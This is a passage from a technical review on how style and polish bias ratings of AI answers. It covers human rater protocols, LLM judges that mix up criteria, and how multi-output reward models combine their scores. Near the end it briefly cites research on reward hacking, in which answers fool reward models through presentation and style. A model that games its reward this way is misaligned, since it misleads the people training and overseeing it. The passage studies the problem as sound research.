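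| 3 | Second expert | Question, answer, list and marks | Corrects the marks and looks for missing claims |
| 4 | Style rater | Question and answer | Scores clarity, tone and length |
| 5 | Overall rater | Question, answer and final marks | Scores helpfulness |

The lister's instructions are to include every factual claim and keep words such as "probably", because removing them would change the claim. Her list includes three claims:

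- The Earth's orbit is an ellipse.
- Winter in the northern half of the world comes when the Earth is farthest from the Sun.
- The extra distance makes winter cold.

The first expert must look up anything she isn't sure of and record her source. She can answer "cannot verify" instead of guessing. She marks the first claim as true and the other two as major errors. The second expert agrees and notes separately that the answer never mentions the Earth's tilt.

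The developer then uses a fixed rule to turn the marks into a correctness score. For example, an answer gets 1 out of 5 if its main explanation is false. Counting errors would be unfair to long answers, a problem Kocmi and colleagues also point out with MQM. Omissions affect the helpfulness score instead of the correctness score.

The style rater is told to assume the facts are right and judge only how well the answer presents them. She gives it 5 for clarity. The overall rater sees the errors before scoring helpfulness and gives the answer 1, because it would leave the user with the wrong explanation.

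This protocol is far too expensive to use on every answer in a large dataset. A developer could use it on a random sample, then check whether a cheaper form gives similar correctness scores for plain and polished answers. If the budget allows only part of the protocol, steps 1 and 2 are the most important.

The developer also mixes in control items that look like ordinary answers. Each item has the four versions described earlier (right or wrong, plain or polished), and each rater sees only one of an item's versions. The errors should be as subtle as real ones, because random words would test whether raters are paying attention rather than whether good writing sways them.

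The first expert never sees the original prose, so any halo in the correctness scores must come from the lister or the second expert. The lister might leave out a false claim because it sounded reasonable in a polished answer. The developer can detect this by comparing the lists made from the two wrong versions, which should contain the same claims. The second expert should correct planted mistakes in the list equally often whether the answer is plain or polished. The style rater should give right and wrong versions the same score when they are equally well written. If the wrong one scores lower, its errors have affected the rater's judgment.

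Suppose the lister and experts together catch 80 of 100 planted errors in plain answers, but 60 of 100 in polished ones. The difference of 20 percentage points has a standard error of about 6, so it is probably real. With only 20 errors of each kind, the standard error would be about 14, and the same difference could easily be chance. HelpSteer2 raters scored only about 75 examples each on average, according to *Diverging Preferences* (2024). If a tenth of those were control items, a developer could detect a halo across the group, but seven or eight items per person would be too few to tell which raters were responsible.

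## Do language models used as raters keep the dimensions apart?

Seven or eight control items are too few to assess one human rater, but a model judge can score thousands of them in an hour. That speed is also why model judges now supply many of the labels that people once gave. GPT-4 produced every score in UltraFeedback, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* notes that developers now also use model judges' verdicts on single criteria directly as training rewards. If good writing sways a model judge, it can affect the whole dataset, rather than just the few dozen answers that one human rater scores.

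A developer can ask a model judge to score every dimension in one call, or make a separate call for each dimension. A single call resembles joint rating by a person. Separate calls isolate the judgments better than separate passes by one person, because the model starts each call without its earlier scores, whereas a person may remember the answer.

Scoring each quality in a separate call seems to make the scores less alike. It is less clear whether this makes the correctness scores more accurate, and the latest comparisons with human labels found no consistent gain.

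### How judges mix up criteria

In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (NLG is natural language generation), Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score summaries for fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency with the source. Most correlations between the model's four scores were much higher than those between human experts' scores for the same summaries. Its scores for one quality sometimes tracked the experts' scores for a different quality more closely than their scores for the same quality. In its written comments on fluency, GPT-3.5 also discussed other qualities.

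Real correlation between the qualities can't explain the gap, because the model and the experts judged the same summaries. Random disagreement among the experts might explain some of it, since noise lowers correlations. Hu and colleagues therefore ran a second test that did not depend on correlations. They took 1,000 texts and damaged each in 18 ways, each meant to harm a single quality. For example, one summary says that Josh wants to buy a tablet. One damaged version misspells some words, and another says that he wants a smartphone. The misspellings should lower the grammar score but not the score for agreement with the source, and the change to "smartphone" should do the reverse.

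Even GPT-4 confused criteria in this test, although each prompt asked it to judge only one. Both models are now several generations old.

*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) found a similar overlap in 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. The researchers used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying factors that could explain the correlations among many scores. Correctness, completeness and style all had loadings (correlations with a factor) above 0.8 on the same factor. Correctness also had a loading of 0.57 on a second factor, which the researchers named "Accuracy", but style loaded on that factor too, at 0.33. Multiplying the loadings of correctness and style on each factor, then adding the products, gives a correlation of about 0.81 between the two scores.

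So the three criteria had largely merged, though safety and conciseness stayed mostly separate from them. Some of the overlap may be true correlation, and running the same factor analysis on verified scores would show how much. Zhu recommends this kind of check for statistics about judges' consistency. Zhu also discusses work by Feuer and colleagues, who compared how consistently four judges scored each factor of a rubric, a measure that clustered errors can inflate too.

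### An audit of 12 judges

*LLM Judges as Raters*, an August 2026 preprint by a single independent researcher, gives the most detailed measurements of halo in model judges. It covers student essays, so its figures may not carry over to answers to users' requests. The researcher pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting any scores.

In the audit, 12 models from four providers marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and 11 of the models also marked 1,400 English school essays. Each model marked every Portuguese essay at least three times, scoring the exam's five competencies in one call each time.

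On the Portuguese essays, residual halo (the correlation left between a judge's scores after allowing for overall quality and severity) averaged 0.26 across the 12 judges, ranging from 0.15 for two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Yet the total scores of Nova 2 Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5 correlated almost equally well with the human totals, at 0.50 and 0.51. A developer who picks a judge by its agreement with people on overall quality would therefore miss this difference in halo.

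Whether model judges show more halo than people depends on the comparison. Under the registered plan, the judges' average had to exceed that of trained human raters by more than 0.10, and it did so by 0.116. But the human figure came from different essays, in a different language and with different scoring criteria. The author then had the judges score the same qualities of the same English essays as the human raters:

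| English essays | Model judges, range | Model judges, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

On either set, no model judge showed more halo than the human rater with the higher halo. The author concludes that there is no credible evidence that model judges show more halo than trained people, and regards the question as open. That is wiser than concluding that the models show less, because the author ran this check only after seeing the first result and, as described earlier, analysing human and model scores together raised the human figures.

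The audit also tested giving each competency its own call, using 125 of the Portuguese essays and six of the cheaper judges. This lowered the median residual halo from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. This test was exploratory, since the author added it after registering the plan.

Part of the drop may occur because, when a model writes five scores in one reply, the earlier scores can influence the later ones. If the first score is high by chance, the next may be high as a result. Separate calls remove this link between chance errors. Removing this link would be a benefit, but it is not the same as judging each quality on its own evidence.

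### Less alike, but more accurate?

As with human raters, scores can become less correlated without becoming more accurate, and the audit does not report whether the separate scores were closer to the human ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, from autumn 2026, allows that check. Its main subject is a cheaper kind of judge that returns probabilities instead of text, but the researchers also ran three ordinary model judges both ways (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash).

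The judges scored 1,021 items from seven public datasets, which the researchers divided into nine sets. The items included HelpSteer2 answers, HealthBench replies, chemistry answers and essays by learners of English. Each judge gave 5,003 verdicts one criterion at a time and, eight days later, gave the same verdicts again with all of an item's criteria in one call. The wording of the criteria did not change. The table gives the effect of separate calls on agreement with the human labels, in percentage points, so a positive number favours separate calls:

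| Items | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers | +0.9 | −0.7 | −2.2 |
| HealthBench replies | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| HelpSteer2 answers | 0.0 | +4.5 | −2.5 |
| Long answers to everyday questions | +5.3 | +1.4 | −2.6 |
| Learners' essays | −5.9 | −6.1 | +1.5 |
| All nine sets | −1.5 | −1.4 | −0.3 |
| All sets except the essays | +0.5 | +0.7 | −1.2 |

Separate calls gave no general improvement. Of the 27 comparisons (three judges on nine sets), only two remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and in both, separate calls did much worse on the learners' essays. Those losses may have more to do with severity than with halo. Luna and Gemini marked the essays more harshly than people did, and a single call made them less harsh. Luna's average went from 1.28 to 1.05 levels below the human scores on a five-level scale.

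Judging the criteria together rather than separately changed 24% of Luna's verdicts, 12% of Gemini's and 23% of DeepSeek's. Repeating identical one-call requests for a tenth of the items changed only 14%, 7% and 12%, so some judgments depended on whether the judge saw the other criteria. On balance, the changes did not bring the judges' verdicts closer to people's.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested the same choice on preferences between answers. Its benchmark has 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. For each pair, an annotator chose the better answer, or declared a tie, on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Annotators worked more carefully than in most crowdwork: they spent 12 minutes per pair on average and were told to check facts when needed. Twelve model judges then compared the same pairs, giving either all their judgments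 in one call or one judgment per call.

Judging each criterion in a separate call made little difference on average when the judges gave only verdicts, but it lowered agreement with people for all 12 judges when they had to write a reason before each verdict. Asking for reasons did not reliably help either, although in Hu and colleagues' study, writing an analysis before the score raised GPT-3.5's average correlation with human scores from 0.40 to 0.52. The reasons were also poor evidence that a verdict was right, because judges could write reasons that fitted verdicts people disagreed with.

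### When the human labels have a halo too

These results are only weak evidence against separate calls, because the human labels may not be reliably separate. Each annotator in PRIMEAPE judged all five criteria for a pair before moving to the next pair. If an annotator's general impression affected several of her choices, a judge with a similar impression would match those choices better than a judge that kept the criteria apart. HelpSteer2 has the same weakness, since its correctness and helpfulness scores are almost interchangeable.

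In the dataset of long answers to everyday questions, the answers came from either ChatGPT or Reddit users. Someone who knew only which source wrote each answer could predict 68.1% of the human labels, about as many as the model judges matched after reading the answers. A judge could therefore match many of the human labels by recognising ChatGPT's style.

PRIMEAPE also contains few cases that would reveal the difference. Annotators declared a tie on truthfulness in 72.4% of pairs. They preferred one answer on one specific criterion and the other answer on another in only 10.2% of pairs. A pair with a plain, true answer and a polished, false one is such a case, but these pairs are too rare to have much effect on the average.

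The chemistry answers avoid some of these problems because, for each criterion, the model checks whether an answer contains a particular point. Scoring the criteria in separate calls made no clear difference for these answers. But a general impression can have little effect on such a specific judgment, even in a shared call, so the result is little evidence of whether separate calls would help with a broad question such as "how correct is this answer?".

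Planted errors give a better test because the experimenter knows which answers are false. In Wu and Aji's experiment, a separate prompt for accuracy helped GPT-4 rank true but ungrammatical answers above fluent false ones. This is the best evidence that separate calls can improve correctness scores, but GPT-4 is a 2023 model, so someone should repeat the experiment with current judges.

### What separate calls cost

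Judging each criterion in a separate call increases the cost by less than it increases the number of requests. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests but cost 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek. Luna's 5,003 verdicts cost $1.84 instead of $1.01, and Gemini's cost $20.59 instead of $11.52. Most of the cost comes from the text the judge writes, including its hidden reasoning, and the judge has to reason about every criterion in either case. The instructions repeated in every request also cost less for Luna and DeepSeek, because their providers store such text and discount it.

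Spending that money on several judges and taking the median score may not beat using the best judge alone. In the same study, the median of the three judges' one-call verdicts was less accurate than the best single judge on all nine sets. Mikhailov and colleagues also found that majority votes among judges did not beat the best one. Model judges tend to make the same mistakes. On all seven sets with graded scales, they agreed with one another more than with the human labels, so averaging their scores may not remove a halo effect they share.

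If the budget allows only one call, the developer can at least vary the order of the criteria. Mikhailov and colleagues cite research by Xu and colleagues in which the order affected the scores when judges rated several criteria together. Shuffling would stop the same quality from always coming first, though it would not remove the influence of one score on the next.

### Telling the judge what to ignore

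A prompt can also list the qualities that a score must leave out. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) give a detailed example in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*. They had developed a way to make models' writing sound less artificial and needed to check that the text was still fluent and relevant, so they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score each quality from 1 to 5 with a separate prompt.

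The fluency prompt defines fluency as grammatical, coherent and natural writing, and lists what the judge must not consider, including relevance, factual accuracy, helpfulness, depth and length. The judge should not penalize false or unsupported claims, because "a factually wrong sentence can still be fluent if it reads smoothly". Nor should it penalize informal language, or technical language if the sentences are clear. If two answers are equally fluent, the judge must call a tie instead of choosing the more accurate one.

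The relevance prompt excludes grammar, confidence, formatting and, in most cases, factual errors and length. An exception applies when users ask for cited or verifiable information, since an answer that doesn't try to provide it ignores part of the request.

Under these rules, the polished explanation of winter that blames the Earth's orbit should get 5 for fluency and probably 5 for relevance. Its mistake should lower neither score, so the developer needs another prompt to catch it. A correctness prompt could use the same method in reverse:

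> Judge only whether the factual claims in the answer are true. Ignore grammar, tone, length, headings and missing details. Treat words such as "probably" and "certainly" as part of the claim. If you cannot tell whether a claim is true, answer "cannot verify".

The third sentence is there because confidence is partly a matter of content. A judge told only to ignore confidence might treat "this probably causes cancer" and "this causes cancer" as the same claim. Not counting missing details is also a choice, and a developer who follows NVIDIA's definition of correctness would have to count them.

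Anand and colleagues checked their judge against a person who scored 60 pairs of answers under similar rules. The person and the judge favoured the same version of the model in all six comparisons of average scores, though the person gave more ties and saw smaller differences. This agreement is mildly encouraging, but the researchers did not run the judge without the list of exclusions, so the check can't show whether the list made any difference.

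Instructions to ignore style also can't help with errors that have nothing to do with style. In Zhu's test of Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge, an answer that lacked a claim on the checklist often had a sentence of similar length on the same topic in its place. The judge marked 10.4% of the missing claims as present, but only 0.1% of the present claims as missing. Telling it to ignore tone and length would probably not have made it stricter.

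A developer can test an exclusion list by writing a right and a wrong answer to each question, each in a plain and a polished version. With 200 questions, that makes 800 answers. A judge could score each answer with and without the list, in a shared call and in a separate one, for a total of 3,200 calls. At the average cost per request in the comparison above, these calls would cost roughly $2 with Luna or $25 with Gemini. Writing the answers and checking that the wrong ones are wrong would cost far more.

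## How is a reward model trained on separate labels, and how are its scores combined?

A reward model for separate ratings is a language model with a small addition, trained to predict several scores for each answer. The developer then has to combine those scores into one number, because the usual algorithms for training a policy need a single reward.

### From an answer to five scores

NVIDIA's reward model for HelpSteer2 is a typical multi-output reward model, meaning that it predicts one score for each dimension. It works in three steps:

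1. A language model reads the request and then the answer. After each word or part of a word, its last layer produces a long list of numbers (a "state") that reflects the text so far.
2. The reward model uses only the state at the end of the answer, because that one reflects the whole text.
3. A linear layer turns this state into five scores. For each dimension it has a separate list of weights. It multiplies every number in the state by the matching weight and adds up the results.

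If *f*(*x*, *y*) is the state for request *x* and answer *y*, *w*ₖ is the list of weights for dimension *k*, and *r*ₖ is the raters' score, the loss for one answer is

Σₖ (*w*ₖ · *f*(*x*, *y*) − *r*ₖ)²

Suppose raters gave an answer 3 for helpfulness, 4 for correctness, 3 for coherence, 1 for complexity and 2 for verbosity, and the model predicts 2.8, 3.5, 3.2, 1.4 and 2.1. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.25, 0.04, 0.16 and 0.01. They add up to 0.50, and half of that comes from correctness. Training adjusts the linear layer and the language model to reduce this total over all the answers.

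Squared error is lowest when the model predicts the average rating for answers of a given kind. If raters give well-written answers an extra half point for correctness, the best prediction includes that half point. The five outputs also share everything except their final weights. If part of the hidden state tracks how polished the prose is, the correctness output can use it as easily as the coherence output can, and nothing in the loss prevents this.

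The scales don't contribute equally to training. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness ratings both have a standard deviation of about 1.27, compared with 0.65 to 0.76 for the other three scales. If a model always predicted each scale's average rating, about 69% of its squared error would come from helpfulness and correctness. Those two scales correlate at .94, so most of what the model can learn from the five scales concerns nearly the same quality.

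### Learning from choices

Raters who only choose between two answers leave no score to predict. A Bradley–Terry reward model has the same structure, usually with one output, and uses the difference between two scores to predict the choice:

*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the raters' choice. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the model gives A a 0.73 probability of being chosen. The loss is then 0.31 if the raters chose A and 1.31 if they chose B.

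A Bradley–Terry model is trained only on the difference between two answers' scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA point out that the model can add a different amount for every request. An answer that scores 4 is therefore not necessarily better than an answer to another request that scores 2. NVIDIA's best Bradley–Terry model scored the answers in RewardBench from −33.5 to about 2.7, and an answer that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. Scores from a regression model, which is trained with squared error, don't have this problem, because a 4 for helpfulness is supposed to mean the same for every request.

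The Bradley–Terry loss also works with separate labels. If raters choose the more truthful answer and the more helpful one separately, as they do in MultiPref, a developer can give the model an output for each and add up the losses. ODIN does this with one output for quality and another for length. It is one of the methods that *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares with its own.

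A bare choice does not record how much better the chosen answer was. NVIDIA's raters did record this, as 1 (slightly better), 2 (better) or 3 (much better). If *m* is this number and Δ is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's, the loss can use it in two ways:

- **Margin:** −log *σ*(Δ − *m*), which asks for a bigger gap when the preference is stronger.
- **Scaled:** −*m* log *σ*(Δ), which gives a strong preference up to three times the weight of a slight one.

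The function *σ* in the formula above turns a difference into a probability. Suppose raters called an answer much better than the other, and the model scores it only 1 point higher. The model has ranked the answers correctly, but the margin loss is still 2.13, while the scaled loss is 0.94. If the model instead scores the worse answer 3 points higher, the margin loss is 6.00 and the scaled loss is 9.15.

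### Ratings against choices

NVIDIA's raters both scored and compared the same answers, so Wang and colleagues could test regression against Bradley–Terry training without changing the requests or the answers. They trained every model starting from Meta's language model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five scales | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
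| Bradley–Terry, ordinary loss | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |

The best regression model and the best Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch were only 0.3 points apart. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels matters little as long as training uses everything the labels record, including the strength of a preference. However, they had choices for only 7,118 pairs after discarding those on which raters disagreed widely or had no clear overall preference, while HelpSteer2 has ratings for 10,681 pairs.

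Training on ratings first and then on choices worked better than training on either alone. To test whether the choices added information, NVIDIA also ran the second stage with choices derived from the helpfulness ratings. That model scored 92.9, no better than the regression model it started from, so the real choices evidently contained information that the ratings did not. Training on choices first and then on ratings gave only 92.2. Wang and colleagues suggest that Bradley–Terry scores, which can be as low as −35, are a poor starting point for predicting ratings from 0 to 4. They raised the best result to 94.1 with ExPO, which extends the change in the model's parameters between the two stages in the same direction.

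NVIDIA tested several saved versions of each model on RewardBench and reported the best, which makes all the scores in this table a little too high and the order of close results less certain.

### Fixed weights

The simplest way to get one reward from several scores is a weighted sum with fixed weights. To train policies with HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues used

reward = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence.

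Here is the formula applied to some invented ratings of the two explanations of winter:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and right | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 6.18 |
| Polished and wrong, rated without a halo | 2.6 | 2.2 | 3.9 | 5.21 |
| Polished and wrong, rated with a halo | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 6.38 |

Without a halo effect, the plain answer's reward is higher by almost a full point. If polish raises the wrong answer's helpfulness score by 0.7 and its correctness score by 0.9, the wrong answer gets the higher reward, even though its correctness score is still lower. Its better coherence adds only 0.4 points of reward, while the halo effect on the other two scales adds about 1.2, so most of the reward for good writing comes through scales that are not supposed to measure it.

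The developer could remove coherence from the formula, and the plain answer would then win by 4.83 to 4.63. But if the halo had raised the wrong answer's correctness score to 3.4 instead of 3.1, the wrong answer would score 4.87 and still win.

The weights alone are a misleading guide to how much each scale affects the reward, because some scores vary more than others. If the model's predictions are as spread out as the raters' scores, a difference of one standard deviation changes the reward by about 1.0 for correctness and about 0.3 for coherence. Moving some weight from correctness (0.8) to helpfulness (0.65) would leave most rankings the same, since answers that score high on one nearly always score high on the other.

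NVIDIA chose the weights that did best on RewardBench, instead of deciding for itself how much style should count. When it tested the reward model, it also gave complexity a weight of 0.55 and verbosity a weight of −0.4. A point of complexity then added over two thirds as much to an answer's score as a point of correctness, so an answer could gain from more expert-sounding language. NVIDIA left complexity and verbosity out of the formula it used to train policies.

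With fixed weights, a point of correctness offsets the same amount of coherence for every request, whether the user asks about a dose of medicine or wants a birthday poem. Each point of correctness also adds the same amount to the combined score, so going from 3 to 4 counts only as much as going from 0 to 1, even though the step from 3 to 4 may determine whether the user can trust the answer.

### What the extra scales add

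NVIDIA's results in the table give little reason to train on five scales if the goal is to predict overall preferences. The model trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0 on RewardBench, slightly better than the five-scale model's 92.4. The five-scale model had an advantage, because Wang and colleagues searched for its best weights on RewardBench itself, trying values from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The search included a weight of 1 for helpfulness and 0 for everything else, so the five-scale model's helpfulness output could not have scored above 92.4 by itself.

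The five-scale model did score higher in one of the benchmark's four categories, Chat-Hard, by 85.5 to 84.2. This category tests fine distinctions between conversational answers, so it is more relevant here than the others, but a difference of 1.3 points represents only a few pairs.

NVIDIA also ran ablations, experiments that change one design choice at a time. The results suggest that clean data mattered at least as much as the number of scales. Keeping the pairs on which raters disagreed widely lowered the score from 93.7 to 92.7, and using every rater's choice instead of the three most similar ones lowered it further, to 92.3. None of the ablations started from a model trained on all five scales, so they can't show whether that training would better prepare a model to learn from choices.

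An earlier comparison is stronger evidence for the same point. Wang and colleagues trained the same base model on HelpSteer and on HelpSteer2, which use the same five scales but differ in their requests, answers and rating process. The model scored 66.1 when trained on HelpSteer and 88.8 when trained on HelpSteer2.

More detailed labels did not help in another of NVIDIA's tests. Wang and colleagues trained models to compare two answers directly. The models scored 88.1 at best when they learned to write out the raters' full reasons before naming the better answer, and 90.0 when they learned only which answer the raters had chosen. The reasons came from a small dataset of free-form comments, so better organised reasons might be more useful.

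Zhang and colleagues report a more favourable result for separate labels. They attached two linear layers to one language model and trained them at the same time, one on overall choices with the Bradley–Terry loss and the other on several ratings with squared error. With a small model, Gemma 2B, and 40,000 choices, the choice output scored 64.2 on RewardBench when trained alone and 71.0 when trained with the HelpSteer2 ratings. Training on the choices also improved the rating outputs. With a larger model, Mistral 7B, the score for their average rose from 66.0 to 79.9.

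However, the joint model learned from both datasets and each comparison model from only one, so some of the gain may come from having more data. Isolating the value of separate scales would have required a version whose second layer learned only helpfulness. NVIDIA's two-stage model had already gained from combining choices with helpfulness ratings alone. The improved Gemma model was also still weak on the Chat-Hard pairs, which matter most for polish. It got 44.1% of them right, up from 37.5%, when guessing would get 50%.

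The stronger reason to use extra scales is that, with separate outputs, the developer can change the weights without collecting new ratings, or treat correctness differently from the other scales.

### Weights that depend on the request

In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built ArmoRM, a reward model that adjusts the weight it gives each score to suit the request, because a safety score matters more for a question about explosives than for one about algebra.

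"Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts" starts with a finished Bradley–Terry reward model based on Llama-3 8B and leaves it unchanged. It adds a linear layer with 19 outputs and trains only that layer, on ratings from eight datasets. The outputs include the five HelpSteer scales, UltraFeedback's scores and several qualities of computer code. HelpSteer's correctness and UltraFeedback's truthfulness stay separate because different raters used different rubrics. Most answers have ratings on only a few of the 19 scales, so the loss ignores the missing ones.

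Training only the last layer takes so little compute that it can be done on an ordinary processor. But the 19 outputs can only recombine features that the original model learned for predicting overall preferences. If those features do not distinguish a true explanation from a fluent false one, the correctness output cannot either, whatever weights the last layer learns.

A second small network, called a gating network, then sets the weights. It takes the language model's state at the end of the request, before the answer begins, and returns 19 non-negative weights that add up to 1. To see why this could help, consider only the correctness and coherence scores of two answers about winter, the plain, correct one and the polished, wrong one rated with a halo. With equal weights, the plain answer gets 3.3 and the polished one 3.5. If the gating network gives correctness a weight of 0.7 because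 the question is factual, the plain answer gets 3.42 and the polished one 3.34. For a poem, the same network could give most of the weight to coherence.

Before applying these weights, ArmoRM corrects for length. Most of its scores rose with verbosity, and since the gating network cannot produce a negative weight, it could not cancel this. The researchers therefore adjusted each score *r*ᵢ as follows:

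*r*ᵢ′ = *r*ᵢ − *λ*ᵢ × verbosity

They chose each *λ*ᵢ so that the adjusted score had no correlation with verbosity in UltraFeedback. Suppose *λ* is 0.4 for correctness, and all scores are between 0 and 1. A long answer that scores 0.7 for correctness and 0.8 for verbosity drops to 0.38. A short answer that scores 0.6 and 0.2 drops to 0.52, so it now ranks higher.

The correction improves the ranking if the long answer scored 0.7 only because it looked thorough, but it reverses a correct ranking if that answer was more accurate. Setting the correlation to zero assumes that length and correctness are truly uncorrelated, which is doubtful when a correct answer needs several steps. The correction also applies to UltraFeedback as a whole, so longer answers could still have an advantage for some kinds of request and a disadvantage for others. It does not remove the effect of a confident tone.

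How the gating network learns its weights is a bigger concern. ArmoRM's was trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on about a million pairs from ten preference datasets, most of which record only which answer was better overall. If raters often preferred fluent answers with mistakes, the network will fit their choices better by giving more weight to style. The combined score then reproduces the raters' balance between correctness and style, which separate ratings were meant to let the developer replace. She can at least inspect the weights for a given request to see the balance.

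ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench (counting an extra category that NVIDIA leaves out), while a Bradley–Terry model based on the same Llama-3 8B scored 83.6. Wang and colleagues credit both the separate outputs and the gating network for the higher score. They did not test ArmoRM with fixed weights, so we can't tell from their results how much the network contributed.

Two of Zhang and colleagues' results make a more informative comparison. Using the same two datasets, their Mistral 7B model scored 79.9 with a plain average of its rating outputs and 89.0 with a gating network like ArmoRM's. The weights clearly matter a great deal, but a plain average of the HelpSteer2 scales is easy to beat because it rewards a point of verbosity as much as a point of correctness. Well-chosen fixed weights might have closed much of the gap.

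### A correctness threshold

In any weighted sum with positive weights, a high enough style score can make up for a low correctness score. To prevent this, a developer can make the reward for style conditional on correctness. Most examples of this come from tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the final answer.

*Train Long, Think Short* (2025) uses the ordinary method for such tasks, a weighted sum of rewards for correctness, length and formatting. A wrong answer of the right length and format still collects two of the three rewards. *StructReward* (2026), which trains models to reason about images as well as text, multiplies most of the reward by correctness instead:

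reward = 0.10 × format + 0.25 × correct + 0.75 × correct × steps × (1 + 0.15 × consistency)

"Correct" is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and "steps" measures how well the reasoning matches a reference. If the other parts also run from 0 to 1, a wrong answer can get at most 0.10, for its format. A right answer gets at least 0.25, and up to about 1.21 if its reasoning is also good, so it always scores higher than a wrong one. *Think Right* (2025) similarly gives a length reward only if the final answer is correct.

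The condition can also be gradual. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose reward is

*F*₁ + *F*₁ × *σ*(*F*₁) × (other rewards),

where *F*₁ measures how well the answer matches a reference, from 0 to 1. A completely wrong answer gets none of the other rewards, a half-right one gets about 31% of them and a perfect one 73%. These other rewards cover qualities such as whether the sources support the answer and how much the search cost. With a simple sum, the agent could earn them on wrong answers.

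A condition of this kind keeps wrong answers from earning credit for style, but it can still discourage right answers that are plain or long. *Think Twice* (2026) analyses a reward of 1 for a short right answer, 0.5 for a long right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for the same request and makes answers below the average less likely. If 12 of 16 answers are right, six of them short and six long, the average reward is 0.56, so training discourages the long right answers. This happens whenever more than two thirds of the answers are right and half of those are long. A bonus for polish would likewise discourage plain right answers on easy questions.

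For ordinary requests, a developer usually has no program that can check the answer and must use the reward model's correctness score. The threshold then works only if a given score means the same thing for every request. Regression on ratings produces such scores, at least in principle, but with Bradley–Terry scores, a 3 may be good for one request and poor for another.

If the developer keeps the HelpSteer2 formula but counts helpfulness and coherence only when correctness is at least 3, the plain right answer about winter still scores 6.18. Without a halo, the polished wrong answer scores only 1.76 because its correctness score of 2.2 is below the threshold. With the halo, its correctness score is 3.1, so helpfulness and coherence count and its total is 6.38, again higher than the right answer's.

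A threshold of 3.5 would stop it. But under NVIDIA's definition, a 3 is also the right score for an answer that contains no false statements but leaves out a small detail, so the higher threshold would give those answers no credit for being helpful or clear. A threshold depends more on the accuracy of the correctness score than a weighted sum does, because a small error near the cut-off can change the reward by several points.

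## Do the separate outputs of a reward model measure separate things?

Putting a weight or threshold on a reward model's correctness output only works if that output responds to correctness. It may track style instead, because a halo effect led raters to score well-written answers as more correct than they were, because the output shares a hidden state with the others, or because well-written answers in the training data really are right more often.

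### What a correlation between outputs can show

The obvious check is to score many answers and see how strongly the outputs correlate. If *w*ⱼ and *w*ₖ are the weights of two outputs and Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden state (how its numbers vary together across the answers), the correlation is

*w*ⱼᵀΣ*w*ₖ / √(*w*ⱼᵀΣ*w*ⱼ × *w*ₖᵀΣ*w*ₖ)

Suppose a reward model's internal state contained two numbers, one for truth and one for polish, with equal variances and a true correlation of 0.6. If the correctness output uses only the truth number and the style output uses only the polish number, their scores correlate at 0.6. If the correctness output also adds a quarter of the polish number, the correlation rises to 0.73. A developer who saw only the 0.73 couldn't tell whether the correctness output was partly scoring polish or whether truth and polish were more strongly correlated in those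 answers.

Comparing the weights directly avoids this problem. The cosine between two outputs' weights is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the example, it is 0 for the clean pair and 0.24 for the leaky one. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents software that can calculate these cosines for all 19 outputs of ArmoRM. But this works in the example only because each number in the state has a single meaning. In a real model, truth and polish may be spread over thousands of numbers, so two outputs with perpendicular weights can still both respond to polish.

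Some evidence suggests that style and reward hacking overlap in reward models' internal representations. *HARVE* (2026) compares a hidden-state direction associated with hacking to one associated with presentation and style. The cosine between them was 0.79 for one type of hack in a small version of the reward model InternLM2, and 0.18 for another type in a larger version. The first figure is based on only 15 answers that fooled the model and the second on only three, and both concern the overall reward, not a correctness output.

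### Crossing errors with changes of style

Changing the answers gives clearer evidence than correlating scores. *RM-Bench*, a benchmark by Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), does this for 1,327 requests in general chat, mathematics, programming and safety. For most requests, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong answer, so a reward model can't succeed just by favouring the stronger model's answers. In chat, the researchers prompted GPT-4o to insert factual errors into good answers, and people checked both versions. In mathematics and programming, they sampled several answers and used automatic tests to pick a right one and a wrong one.

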